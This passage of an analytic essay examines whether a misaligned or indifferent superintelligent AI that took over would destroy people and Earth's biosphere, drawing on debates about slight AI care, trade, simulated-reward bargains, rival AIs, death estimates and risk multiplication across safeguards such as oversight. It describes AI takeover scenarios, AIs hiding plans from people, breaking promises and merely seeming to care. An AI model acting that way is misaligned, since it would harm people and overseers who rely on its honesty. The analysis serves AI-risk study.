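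Christiano's answer works better for people than for forests, because an AI can ask only people whether they object to being replaced. An AI with a slight liking for rainforests might therefore be content with a more colourful one, a simulated one, or a file of genomes. The forests would be safer if the AI were reluctant to interfere with existing living things. One commenter under Soares's post expects a motive like this to arise from training on human culture, and thinks it might cover animals. Such a motive would give the AI a reason not to destroy the forests it found, but no reason to create forests on a bare planet.

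### Values that are nearly right

Soares's worry rests on Yudkowsky's broader idea that human value is fragile. An AI that pursued almost everything people care about but left out boredom, for instance, might replay one excellent experience for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. A slightly wrong goal may favour much the same outcomes as the right one in familiar situations, but an agent that optimises hard will search a much larger range of possibilities. There the two goals may be unrelated, so the best outcome judged by the wrong goal would be no better than a random one judged by the right goal.

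Carlsmith says that this is not an airtight argument, and that someone would have to explain when and why the two goals come apart. A simple case shows why that matters. Suppose an agent ranks possible futures by a score that has a correlation of 0.9 with their true value, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution. If it picks a future five standard deviations above the mean on its score, the expected true value is

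0.9 × 5 = 4.5

standard deviations above the mean. Choosing an extreme future costs little here because the correlation holds all the way out.

An AI that valued something about nature might still replace it. Suppose an AI wanted the greatest possible mass of living plants. Among existing landscapes, it would favour rainforest over car parks. But if it could cover the Earth with anything, it might choose tanks of a single fast-growing alga.

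Carlsmith also objects that the argument applies to most human values too. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky counts as a loss of nearly all value. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would each see the other's ideal universe as almost worthless. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many humans would produce something far better than paperclips. He allows that humans resemble each other more than they resemble AIs, but nobody has shown how much resemblance is enough.

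In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he says he takes the concern seriously but is less worried by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are, because developers don't have to give AIs long-term goals that the developers would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. Sparing the planet is an example of a less demanding aim. An AI would need a precise theory of what makes a forest valuable to create the best possible forest, but not to refuse to clear existing ones.

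### Trade with people

Even an indifferent agent could have reasons to leave people and nature alone. While it needs people to run mines and power stations, for example, it has a reason to keep them alive and their farmland productive. Sceptics of such trade often answer that people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants are so weak that people can take whatever they have.

Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is mostly wrong. Ants could clean pipes, repair cracks and chase other insects off crops, and people can't force them to do it. A colony that takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass moves about 70 grams a day, which she reckons is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, costing around $3, and allows $5 for wages. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. People don't hire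 ants because there is no way to explain the job to them or promise them pay, but an AI could do both with people. Even a creature with no skills could agree to get out of the way, which would be easier than killing it.

Her argument shows that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. But she concedes that people will eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Soares expects trade to end when an AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, and he notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented.

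An earlier agreement might not help after that. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to have a human sense of honour. They add that nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep it.

Like Grace's ants, a forest can't negotiate. It could benefit from trade only if someone else made its survival a condition of the deal. People might do that, but they would probably be bargaining for their own lives at the same time.

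### Payment from elsewhere

An AI might instead preserve life on Earth to trade with someone more powerful than humanity. If it spreads through space, it might keep that life in case it meets aliens who value it. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate predict each other's behaviour and act as if they had made a deal.

A version that uses simulations has been around since at least 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed it on an internet message board, according to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that treat their makers well. A real AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't one of the simulated ones. If it gives a probability *p* to being in such a simulation, and the reward is worth a share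 *b* of what it could gain in reality, it should spare the Earth when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

If the reward is worth a millionth of a universe and sparing the Earth means giving up a billionth, a probability of just over 0.1% of receiving the reward is enough to justify sparing it. If sparing the Earth means giving up a ten-thousandth, no probability below 99% is enough.

Soares rejects hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but selling recordings would not require leaving anyone alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares outside payment to Pascal's wager with several gods who want different things, since some buyers might want a free and living humanity and others might prefer a frozen copy or a zoo. Stored copies would suit more buyers because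 the AI could rebuild the original later. Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something humans consider as bad as death.

Habryka finds the case for trade stronger than the case for kindness, but sees a circularity in it. Humanity has something to offer only if it has a real chance of building an AI it can control, because it would deliver its side of the trade in the worlds where it succeeds.

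The problem of stored copies is worse for nature. A buyer interested in the Earth's species might be satisfied with their genomes and a detailed scan of the Amazon. The AI would then have a reason to study the biosphere carefully before destroying it.

### Rival AIs

A powerful rival could defend nature, or offer other AIs something in return for leaving it alone. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance of caring enough about the Earth to protect it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one cared, but almost no chance that they all did. Nature's survival would then depend on whether the AIs that cared could stop the others or make a deal with them. A deal might take few resources, since the Earth would be worth so little to each of the others.

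A commenter under Soares's post notes that several AIs could also agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another points to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples.

Competition might also eliminate whatever care the first AIs had. One contributor to the 2024 discussion of slight niceness imagines many generations of AIs building other AIs, in which those best at seizing resources leave the most successors. Small amounts of care would then disappear unless the AIs learned to coordinate early. Greenblatt objected that an AI which wanted long-term power could protect humans and still compete, provided this took almost none of its resources. He accepts that in an all-out race, protecting humans could take more than an AI would give if it were willing to spare only a millionth or a billionth of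 its resources, because it might have to build huge shelters while its rivals heated the oceans. Even a short delay can use up more than that. If industry doubles every year, an AI that pauses for a month ends up about 6% smaller than a rival that doesn't.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Based on these considerations, several people have guessed how likely mass deaths would be if a misaligned AI took over. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion of Soares's post, apparently Greenblatt, first gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later revised his estimates to about a 40% chance that it would kill more than half of people and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%.

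Greenblatt's 2025 notes show where his numbers come from. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from its own values or from outside payment, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough:

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from any active wish to kill people, he expects about half of all people to die on average and gives extinction a 25% chance. In a later comment, he raised his estimate for deaths from industrial expansion from 25% to perhaps 35%.

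The reader on Redwood Research's site accepts the structure of this calculation but puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10–15% at most. Almost all of that comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from values learned in training. The reader expects that any care that survived a failure of alignment would take a form like simulated people who say "amazing work" all day.

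In a 2026 post, Levin disputes Greenblatt's result. He expects either few deaths or extinction, partly because armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, after which little limits them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, since current systems that defy people usually seem to have lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. An agent like that might not follow the threshold model.

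| Estimate | If a misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% chance that billions die |
| 2023 commenter, first version | 50% chance that more than 99% die; 33% that everyone dies |
| The same commenter, revised | 40% chance that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | about 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | about 89% of people die on average |

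Levin's 89% is less far from the other figures than it looks. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer. If half of people die on average in the middle case, the first two cases together give

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

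So he seems to count almost no takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers quite possible.

The definitions of death differ too. The 2023 commenter did not count people as dead if the AI preserved their brains and later revived them, while Greenblatt counts scanning someone's brain without consent as death if the person would still object after thinking it over. None of the estimates covers the biosphere, so a person living in a shelter on a dead planet counts as a survivor in all of them.

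## What human treatment of nature shows

Estimates like these rest on guesses about minds nobody has built. Humans are the only observed case of a species with overwhelming power over the others. How much reassurance their treatment of nature offers depends on why they have left so much of it intact.

### The human record

Ecologists measure the human share of plant growth as "human appropriation of net primary production". Net primary production is the growth that remains after plants have met their own energy needs, and people appropriate it by harvesting it or changing land so that less grows there. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* puts the appropriation at 30% of pre-industrial plant growth, three times the limit its researchers consider safe. Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026) reports a figure of about a quarter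 of potential growth on land for the 2026 edition. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that people have cut back, since Live Science's *We're rapidly running out of time* (2026) reports that the biosphere is still deteriorating in that edition.

Wild mammals weigh roughly 60 million tonnes, and about two-thirds of that is whales, seals and other sea mammals. Farmed mammals weigh about 630 million tonnes and people about 390 million, so wild mammals make up less than 6% of the combined weight.

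Each year, 100 to 1,000 of every million species die out, according to the Potsdam researchers, who set the safe limit at 10. Half of today's species would be gone in about 7,000 years if the rate stayed at 100, or in about 700 years if it stayed at 1,000.

The conservation organisation WWF tracks 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species. These populations shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022, according to Último Segundo's *O que a sexta extinção em massa da Terra significa para os humanos* (2026). WWF's index takes the geometric mean of the proportional changes in each population, though people often misread the result as the share of wild animals lost. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another stays at 10,000, the index shows a 68% decline, because √(0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.32, but the total number of animals has fallen by less than 1%. About half of the populations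 are stable or growing, according to ČT24's *Za padesát let zmizely tři čtvrtiny volně žijících obratlovců* (2026).

Much of nature remains. Forests cover 59% of their original area and are shrinking more slowly than before. About 17% of land and nearly a tenth of the sea are protected, though some governments barely enforce the rules. At least two-thirds of the world's plant growth still goes to other species.

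### Care, dependence, or lack of means

People may have left some of nature intact because they care about it or because they depend on it. More than 75% of food crops rely at least partly on animal pollinators, Último Segundo reports, so a farmer who cared nothing for bees would still want some around. People may also have lacked the means or the need to take the rest. For example, nobody has found a profitable use for most of the deep sea.

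Human dependence on nature does not reliably protect it. Wetlands in southern Ontario filter water that would otherwise cost about C$4.2 billion a year to treat, but people destroyed about 85% of the world's wetlands between 1700 and 2000. People who drained marshes kept the new farmland, while everyone downstream shared the loss of clean water.

Evidence also suggests that people have had limited needs. A 2013 study summarised by The Journalist's Resource found that human appropriation of plant growth doubled in the 20th century while the population nearly quadrupled, so the amount per person fell by about half. Farmers had learned to get more food from each hectare, and people can eat only so much, so their appetite for food is close to satiable in the sense used earlier.

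A likelihood ratio shows how far the overall record favours one of these explanations over another. It is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it multiplies the odds a person started with:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | care) / P(observation | lack of means)

Suppose a world where people spared nature mainly out of care had a 30% chance of turning out much like ours. If a world where they spared it mainly because they lacked the means to convert it also had a 30% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing how our world turned out doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. The same is true if they spared it mainly because they depended on it. Even if the chance under lack of means were 20%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and someone who had thought care and lack of means equally likely would then be 60% confident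 in care.

The fact that humans haven't destroyed the whole biosphere is, by itself, even weaker evidence. They need it for food and oxygen and would not have survived destroying it, so anyone able to ask the question would find a living planet whichever explanation is true.

The standard response depends little on which explanation is right. An indifferent agent doesn't care about nature by definition, and under premise 5 it has the means to convert the planet. It would also stop depending on living things once its machines could run without people. The human precedent is therefore no objection to the conditional claim. The precedent could still matter for an agent that cares slightly, because it might show how much a little care can achieve.

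### Species that people could do without

We can learn whether care has achieved anything by looking at species that people don't need and could easily eliminate. If people spare those species anyway, they probably care about them.

Smallpox is the clearest case of deliberate eradication, although biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive. It killed some 300 million people in the 20th century. A vaccination campaign ended its spread for around $300 million, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still hold samples, mainly for research. The eradication shows that people will sometimes destroy a species on purpose, but it is little evidence of how much they care about nature, because someone who valued every species would almost certainly have made the same choice.

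The New World screwworm is a harder case. Its larvae eat the flesh of living animals, including livestock and sometimes people. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people could be justified in wiping out the species. The paper's 19 authors include ethicists, biologists and social scientists.

North America got rid of the fly by breeding huge numbers, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from planes. Wild females that mated with the sterile males produced no young. Doing this across most of South America would probably be too expensive. Scientists have since made a strain whose female larvae survive only if they get the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can therefore raise only males, which is cheaper, and use less radiation, which leaves them fitter to mate. A gene drive, which passes a trait to nearly all offspring,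 could lower the cost further but needs more research.

Removing the screwworm fly from North and Central America is not known to have done much environmental harm. Most of the authors find the case for complete eradication compelling. They conclude that a species has high value, but that this value does not override everything else. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species*, an essay by four of them, also calls for local communities to take part in such decisions and for careful study of the environmental effects. But the screwworm has survived in South America mostly because eradicating it there costs so much, so its survival is poor evidence that people care about it.

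Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, and a gene drive might one day wipe out the *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes that spread it. If any one of these species disappeared, another mosquito would probably fill its ecological role. Still, Kaebnick and colleagues note that most commentators don't call for the mosquito's extinction, because eliminating the malaria parasite would be enough. That would also be a deliberate extinction, but they find it easier to justify. Choosing the less destructive method is equally consistent with caring about mosquitoes and with worrying about unforeseen damage to ecosystems.

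Their discussion of rats and mice is stronger evidence. On many islands, these animals threaten native birds with extinction, and a gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison. But Kaebnick and colleagues would not allow this if it carried a non-negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide, and they know of no commentator who would, even though few people would miss the black rat. Suppose there is an 80% chance that experts would take this position if they valued species for themselves, and a 40% chance if they were only being cautious about ecosystems. The likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise someone's confidence that the experts value species for themselves from 50% to 67%. However, these experts chose to attend a workshop on the ethics of extinction, so their opinions may not be typical.

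The recovery of wild tigers is evidence that people care about them. Tigers kill people and livestock, no economy depends on them, and in 2010 only about 3,200 were left in the wild. Hunters could have killed the rest, but by 2025 there were about 5,700, according to ČT24. Suppose the chance of such a recovery was 50% if people cared about tigers and 10% if they didn't. The recovery would then be five times as likely if people cared, which would raise someone's confidence that they do from 50% to 83%. Tourism may explain part of the recovery, and WWF has an interest in publicising its successes. But people who will never see a wild tiger give money to protect them, which is hard to explain by dependence on tigers or an inability to wipe them out.

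People don't extend this care to every species. When biologists rescued the California condor, they treated the birds for lice and apparently wiped out a louse that lived only on condors. Keeping a few lice alive would have taken little effort, but almost nobody wanted to. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites, or an old habit of ranking species from low to high, influences which extinctions people will accept.

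Human care for nature seems to have saved some animals that people admire, but it can't explain most of what survives. Few people defend the organisms in soil and on the sea floor, which have survived mainly because people had no reason to remove them.

### The last man

People who protect real species usually have several motives. In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley described a hypothetical that removes most of them. In it, the last man alive after the collapse of civilisation sets about killing every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. No human will ever need or miss them, so if he does something wrong, it can't be because he harms other people.

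Routley thought the last man plainly does wrong. He argued that prevailing Western ethics could not explain why, since it allowed people to do as they liked provided they didn't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Many philosophers have since used the case to argue that nature has intrinsic value.

The last man also gains nothing from destroying the forests, so condemning him requires only that nature count for something, however little. In the threshold model, even a weight of one trillionth is reason enough to spare them.

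Another version of Routley's thought experiment comes closer to planet conversion. The last people, who know they can't have children, kill off the wild animals, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may do it just to meet their reasonable needs, or to keep themselves busy. Someone who condemns the last man might hesitate here. We would learn much more about how much that person values the forest by asking whether the last people should clear the Amazon if it gave each of them another ten years of life.

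Judging that the last people act wrongly is also different from predicting that real people in their position would stop. A separate question is how much we can learn from a choice that nobody will face.

### Two readings of the precedent

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human drive to preserve nature as "spotty at best". They overlook the many times it has lost out to other goals, since better technology might let people have both. They object that people choose what to save according to all their other values. For example, people campaign for pandas, but few noticed as the gastric-brooding frog died out.

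They also raise Soares's worry that an AI might redesign humans. Just as people might alter screwworms to provide an anaesthetic or to lay their eggs in plants, an AI might produce a new breed of humans without loneliness or music. Their main argument is still that an AI probably wouldn't have such a drive.

The redesign argument is stronger for humans than for nature. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people would lead flourishing lives, and an edited humanity might not. Making screwworms gentler, however, would leave the biosphere in place. An AI that went much further, for example by removing all predators, might damage ecosystems badly, but it would have no reason to cover the planet with solar panels.

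Others reply that even weak human care has prevented total destruction. Conservation spending is a rough measure of how weak that care is. ČT24 reports that $220 billion went to protecting and restoring nature in 2023. That is about 0.2% of world output, or 2,000 times the one-millionth share discussed in debates about slight care. Some of the money bought clean water and healthy fisheries for people's own use, so the part that reflects intrinsic care is smaller, but it would have to be a tiny fraction of the total to fall below a millionth of world output.

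In the same year, $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature, about 33 times as much. Pessimists can point out that a little care has not stopped the damage. Optimists have a good answer, which is that humans have to give up a lot to spare nature, because they need land for food and live on the same surface as everything else. An agent with industry in space might have to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare the Earth, so it could care far less than people do and still leave more of nature alone. But this assumes that the agent cares at all, and we can't learn that from how humans treat nature.

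The human record is also only one case. Someone with no idea how often a dominant species leaves much of nature intact might treat every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. One favourable case would then raise their probability that the next such species does the same from 1/2 to 2/3. Even that small increase is justified only if an AI resembles humans in the ways that matter, but an AI would not need air, crops or pollinators.

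Pessimists argue that because humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and now control their future, a much cleverer AI might control ours. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a tentative forum post, objects that this argument also relies on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The post identifies no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. Humans may instead have crossed some divide that other animals haven't, but whether AIs would cross another is an open question.

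Several readers suggested that the divide is the ability to build up knowledge over generations. One argued that humans have already crossed it, so an AI's only advantage could be building up knowledge faster. Others thought speed might be enough, especially for a system that can copy itself in minutes and be expert in every field at once. For most of their history, humans had little more power over the world than other large animals. They gained most of their power through farming, writing and industry, without becoming much more intelligent.

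This disagreement is about premise 5, whether an AI would get the power. How humans treat chimpanzees is relevant to what the AI would then do, and the comparison is not encouraging. Some people devote their lives to protecting chimpanzees, but at most a few hundred thousand of the animals are left in the wild. People have cleared the chimpanzees' forests mainly for timber and farmland.

### What people would do with the Sun

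If people have spared much of nature because they lacked the means to take it, they may spare less as their technology improves. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay that started a long debate on LessWrong in 2025, predicts an extreme case in which somebody turns at least half of the Sun's mass into computers and other machines within 10,000 years, rather than just surrounding it with collectors. The essay argues that the energy in a machine's matter limits how much computing it can do, and that nearly all the matter within four light years is in the Sun.

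The author thinks the powers of the time would take the Sun to build machines whether or not they cooperated. Competing groups would do it because more machines would give them an advantage. A united civilisation might be more reluctant to do anything hard to reverse, but the author expects it to go ahead anyway, since it could later turn the machines into other machines. One reader called taking the Sun the environmentalist option, because hydrogen that the Sun burns is gone for good. Another replied that environmentalism means letting things work as they naturally do.

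The 10,000-year timetable looks doubtful. One reader estimated that pulling the Sun apart would take about 20 million years of its energy output, with half of that already present as heat. Supplying the rest in 10,000 years would take about a thousand times the Sun's power. The builders would need a much more powerful energy source, and the essay doesn't describe one.

Most of the argument was about whether humanity would want to convert the planet. One reader thought that people probably wouldn't if they stayed in charge, and that if it did happen, the cause would probably be something terrible, such as a fanatical dictatorship. Many people will want to live on Earth in their own bodies and raise children there, and no majority would vote to bulldoze it. Another reader found it horrifying to leave so much unused, and estimated that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies permanently out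 of reach. That estimate seems to count every galaxy in the observable universe. Only about 20 billion are close enough to reach, and the same fraction of those is about eight. Someone else asked why anybody should mourn unused galaxies that would take billions of years to reach.

A civilisation could also compromise by dismantling other stars first, or by taking only 0.1% of the Sun, which would make no difference on Earth. It could even replace the Sun with artificial lighting that looked the same from the ground and used less than a billionth of the Sun's present output.

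People would be expected to vote against bulldozing the Earth largely because they want somewhere to live, so such a vote is only partly evidence that they care about nature. If voters would be content with artificial sunlight, they might be content with artificial forests too. Both sides of the debate know how humans have treated nature so far, but they disagree about what humans would do if they could replace the natural world and live comfortably without it, because no society has yet had that power.

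## Whether an imagined action is evidence about risk

Nobody has seen an AI with unopposed control of a planet. The standard response describes what an indifferent agent would do in that position, and people who find the description convincing often become more worried about AI. A critic can reply that these people have learned nothing about the world, because somebody made up the agent, gave it a goal, removed everything that might have stopped it, and reported what it did. The same person could have made AI look harmless by making up a different agent.

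This critique combines three independent claims: that an AI will probably never have enough power to convert the planet, that an AI with that power would probably use it for something else, and that an imagined action comes from the imaginer's assumptions, not from observation. Someone who expects an AI to take over next year could still agree that imagining what it would do afterward is not evidence that it will do it.

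### Whether an AI would get the power

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a three-person team that tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain very potent greenhouse gases would leave people nowhere to live.

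Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed.

Only some of this applies to planet conversion. An indifferent agent wouldn't need to aim for extinction, because its building work would kill people and forests anyway. It also wouldn't have to kill everyone to be unopposed, since a few hundred thousand people in hiding could hardly stop it from covering a continent with solar panels. Gaining unopposed power may therefore be easier than causing extinction. But the agent would still need to control mines, factories and power stations and run them without human help.

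The pseudonymous blogger SE Gyges has a different reason for doubting that an AI would get such power. Some earlier writers feared that a program on a basement computer might improve itself so quickly that it left human society behind. Gyges replies in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that modern AI needs far more electricity and computing power than a basement can supply, so people have to watch perhaps five companies instead of thousands of basements. Gyges admits that much more efficient algorithms or computers would undermine this argument. It also has little force against an AI that starts out inside one of those companies, which already have the electricity it needs.

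### Whether it would use the power this way

An AI with the power to convert the planet might not do so. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects to instrumental convergence much as Gallow does, arguing that an agent can find power useful without wanting more of it whatever the consequences. Svarc adds that more capable agents may want more resources but may also have more goals, such as avoiding violent conflict or deferring to people.

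The difficulty of gaining power no longer matters once the agent has unopposed power. Svarc's point about other goals still holds, because an agent with many goals may have one that it couldn't achieve if the biosphere died.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges disputes a common reason for expecting an AI to be indifferent, which is that so few possible minds share human values that an AI is very unlikely to. The paper compares this to an argument creationists sometimes make, that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible sequences work. Both arguments wrongly assume a random choice from all the possibilities. Evolution can get from one working protein to another in small steps, as it could with the proteins for seeing red and green, which are about 96% alike. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, and each new system resembles earlier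 ones.

Gyges accepts the orthogonality thesis and agrees that incautious developers could build a dangerous mind. The objection is a good answer to anyone who estimates a probability by counting possible minds. But however many possible minds there are, training may not work as intended. For instance, it may reward an AI for seeming to care.

### Multiplying the two probabilities

The probability of planet conversion by this route is

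P(conversion) = P(power) × P(converts given power)

where "power" includes having enough time to use it. Suppose the standard response persuades someone to raise the chance of conversion given power from 0.5 to 0.9. The effect on their estimate of the risk depends on how likely they think it is that an AI will get the power.

| P(power) | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
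| 50% | 25% | 45% |

The risk rises to 1.8 times its earlier level in both cases, but that is an increase of 0.8 percentage points in one and 20 in the other. The risk also can't be higher than P(power). If someone thinks an AI has a 2% chance of getting unopposed power, no argument about what it would then do can raise their estimate of the risk above 2%.

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 is generous, because the standard response is only about indifferent agents. Suppose an AI that gains unopposed power has a 50% chance of being indifferent, and would convert the planet only if it were. Raising the chance of conversion from 0.5 to 0.9 for indifferent agents then raises the chance for any AI that gains such power only from 0.25 to 0.45. With a P(power) of 2%, the risk goes from 0.5% to 0.9%.

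Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate a broader risk by multiplying probabilities in a similar way. They count humanity as destroyed if AI causes extinction, near-extinction or the loss of human autonomy within the next few thousand years. Four things could prevent this. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or people could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If neither happened, the AI's goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable any system that intended to (oversight). Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each safeguard fails if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four chances.

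Several imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. The alignment fan considers alignment the most promising safeguard, and the cultural plateau fan prefers a ban. The table combines each forecaster's four numbers into two.

| Forecaster | Extremely powerful AI appears | It then destroys humanity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
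| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working and the pessimist gives each 10%. These differences multiply across the safeguards, so their final estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to estimate the risk at below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never appear must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did.

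An argument that powerful AIs will probably be indifferent would lower the estimated chance of alignment. If the moderate optimist lowered that estimate from 50% to 10%, the overall risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%. For someone who gave each of the other three safeguards a 90% chance of working, the same change would raise the risk from 0.05% to 0.09%.

None of these figures is an estimate of planet conversion, because an AI could end human autonomy and leave the forests intact. The table's two columns also don't quite match the two factors in the formula. People may still be able to switch off an "extremely powerful" AI, so oversight partly belongs under P(power).

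### Whether such estimates can be trusted

In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Leonard Dung argues that their method may overestimate the risk because people could survive in ways nobody has considered. For example, many superhuman AIs might hold each other in check even if none were aligned or under human control. A forecaster who instead adds up the ways AI could cause a catastrophe may underestimate the risk, since the list will be incomplete. Dung suggests using the first method for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

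Planet conversion by an indifferent agent is only one possible catastrophe, so a low estimate for it doesn't imply a low estimate for AI risk as a whole.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be surprising if the friend skipped it for a reason not on the list. The comparison seems too reassuring, because we have plenty of experience with people skipping parties and none with a civilisation living through the arrival of superintelligence.

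Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that the safeguards may depend on each other. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and they couldn't rely on those overseers if alignment had failed. If half of the chance that oversight works comes from methods that need aligned AI, then once alignment has failed, that chance falls from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's estimate becomes

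0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

So the method gives an upper bound only if forecasters have also allowed for dependence of this kind.

Grossi adds that unknown safeguards could instead lower the result. One extra safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve the original 6.25%, and four would reduce it to about 0.4%. Since nobody knows how many safeguards there are, Grossi doubts that anyone can give a sensible number or even a range. But we can still say how much a particular argument should change an estimate when everything else stays the same. The factor of 1.8 is one such result, and it holds for any P(power).

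### Why a derivation is not an observation

Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio, as was done earlier with the human record, is called Bayesian updating. Suppose someone gives even odds that the first AI to gain unopposed power will be indifferent to nature. They then see one of its predecessors drain a protected marsh to save a little money. If this was four times as likely if the later AI will be indifferent as if it will not, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

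Now suppose that instead of watching an AI, they derive the conclusion that an agent satisfying all five premises would convert the planet. If the derivation is valid, it is valid whatever real AIs turn out to be like. Its probability is therefore 1 on either hypothesis:

P(derivation holds | indifferent) / P(derivation holds | not indifferent) = 1 / 1 = 1

A consequence derived from assumptions adds no evidence of risk, because the derivation would be the same whether or not the risk is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who treats the paperclip maximiser's behaviour as a data point about AI counts their own assumptions twice, once as premises and again as evidence.

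Gyges makes a related complaint, that people who think AI doom is inevitable have no criteria for what would prove them wrong. Gyges thinks they should have become less worried when it turned out to be relatively easy to convey human values to language models. The conditional claim about unopposed power is hard to test, since the only direct test would be to give an indifferent AI unopposed power over a planet. But researchers can test some of the premises separately, for instance by looking for signs of indifference in existing systems.

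### What working out an implication can teach

The calculation with a likelihood ratio of 1 assumes a perfect reasoner who already knows every consequence of their beliefs. Real people work out consequences one at a time. Murphy's waste-heat calculation, for example, could surprise someone who expected energy use on Earth to grow steadily for another thousand years and the planet to remain pleasant. They would have to give up one of these beliefs, even though they had observed nothing new.

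The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a difficulty of this kind, the problem of old evidence. Since the 19th century, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. In 1915, Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so they had to give it a probability of 1 whether or not the theory was true, which by the usual rule meant it couldn't support any theory.

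Daniel Garber answers that physicists learned in 1915 that the theory implied the shift. Someone unsure whether an implication holds can give it a probability below 1, then update on learning that it does.

The same approach works for planet conversion. Suppose someone hasn't yet checked the standard response, and thinks it equally likely to hold up or to have a serious gap. They would put the chance of conversion given power at 0.9 if it holds up and at 0.1 if it doesn't, so they start at

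0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

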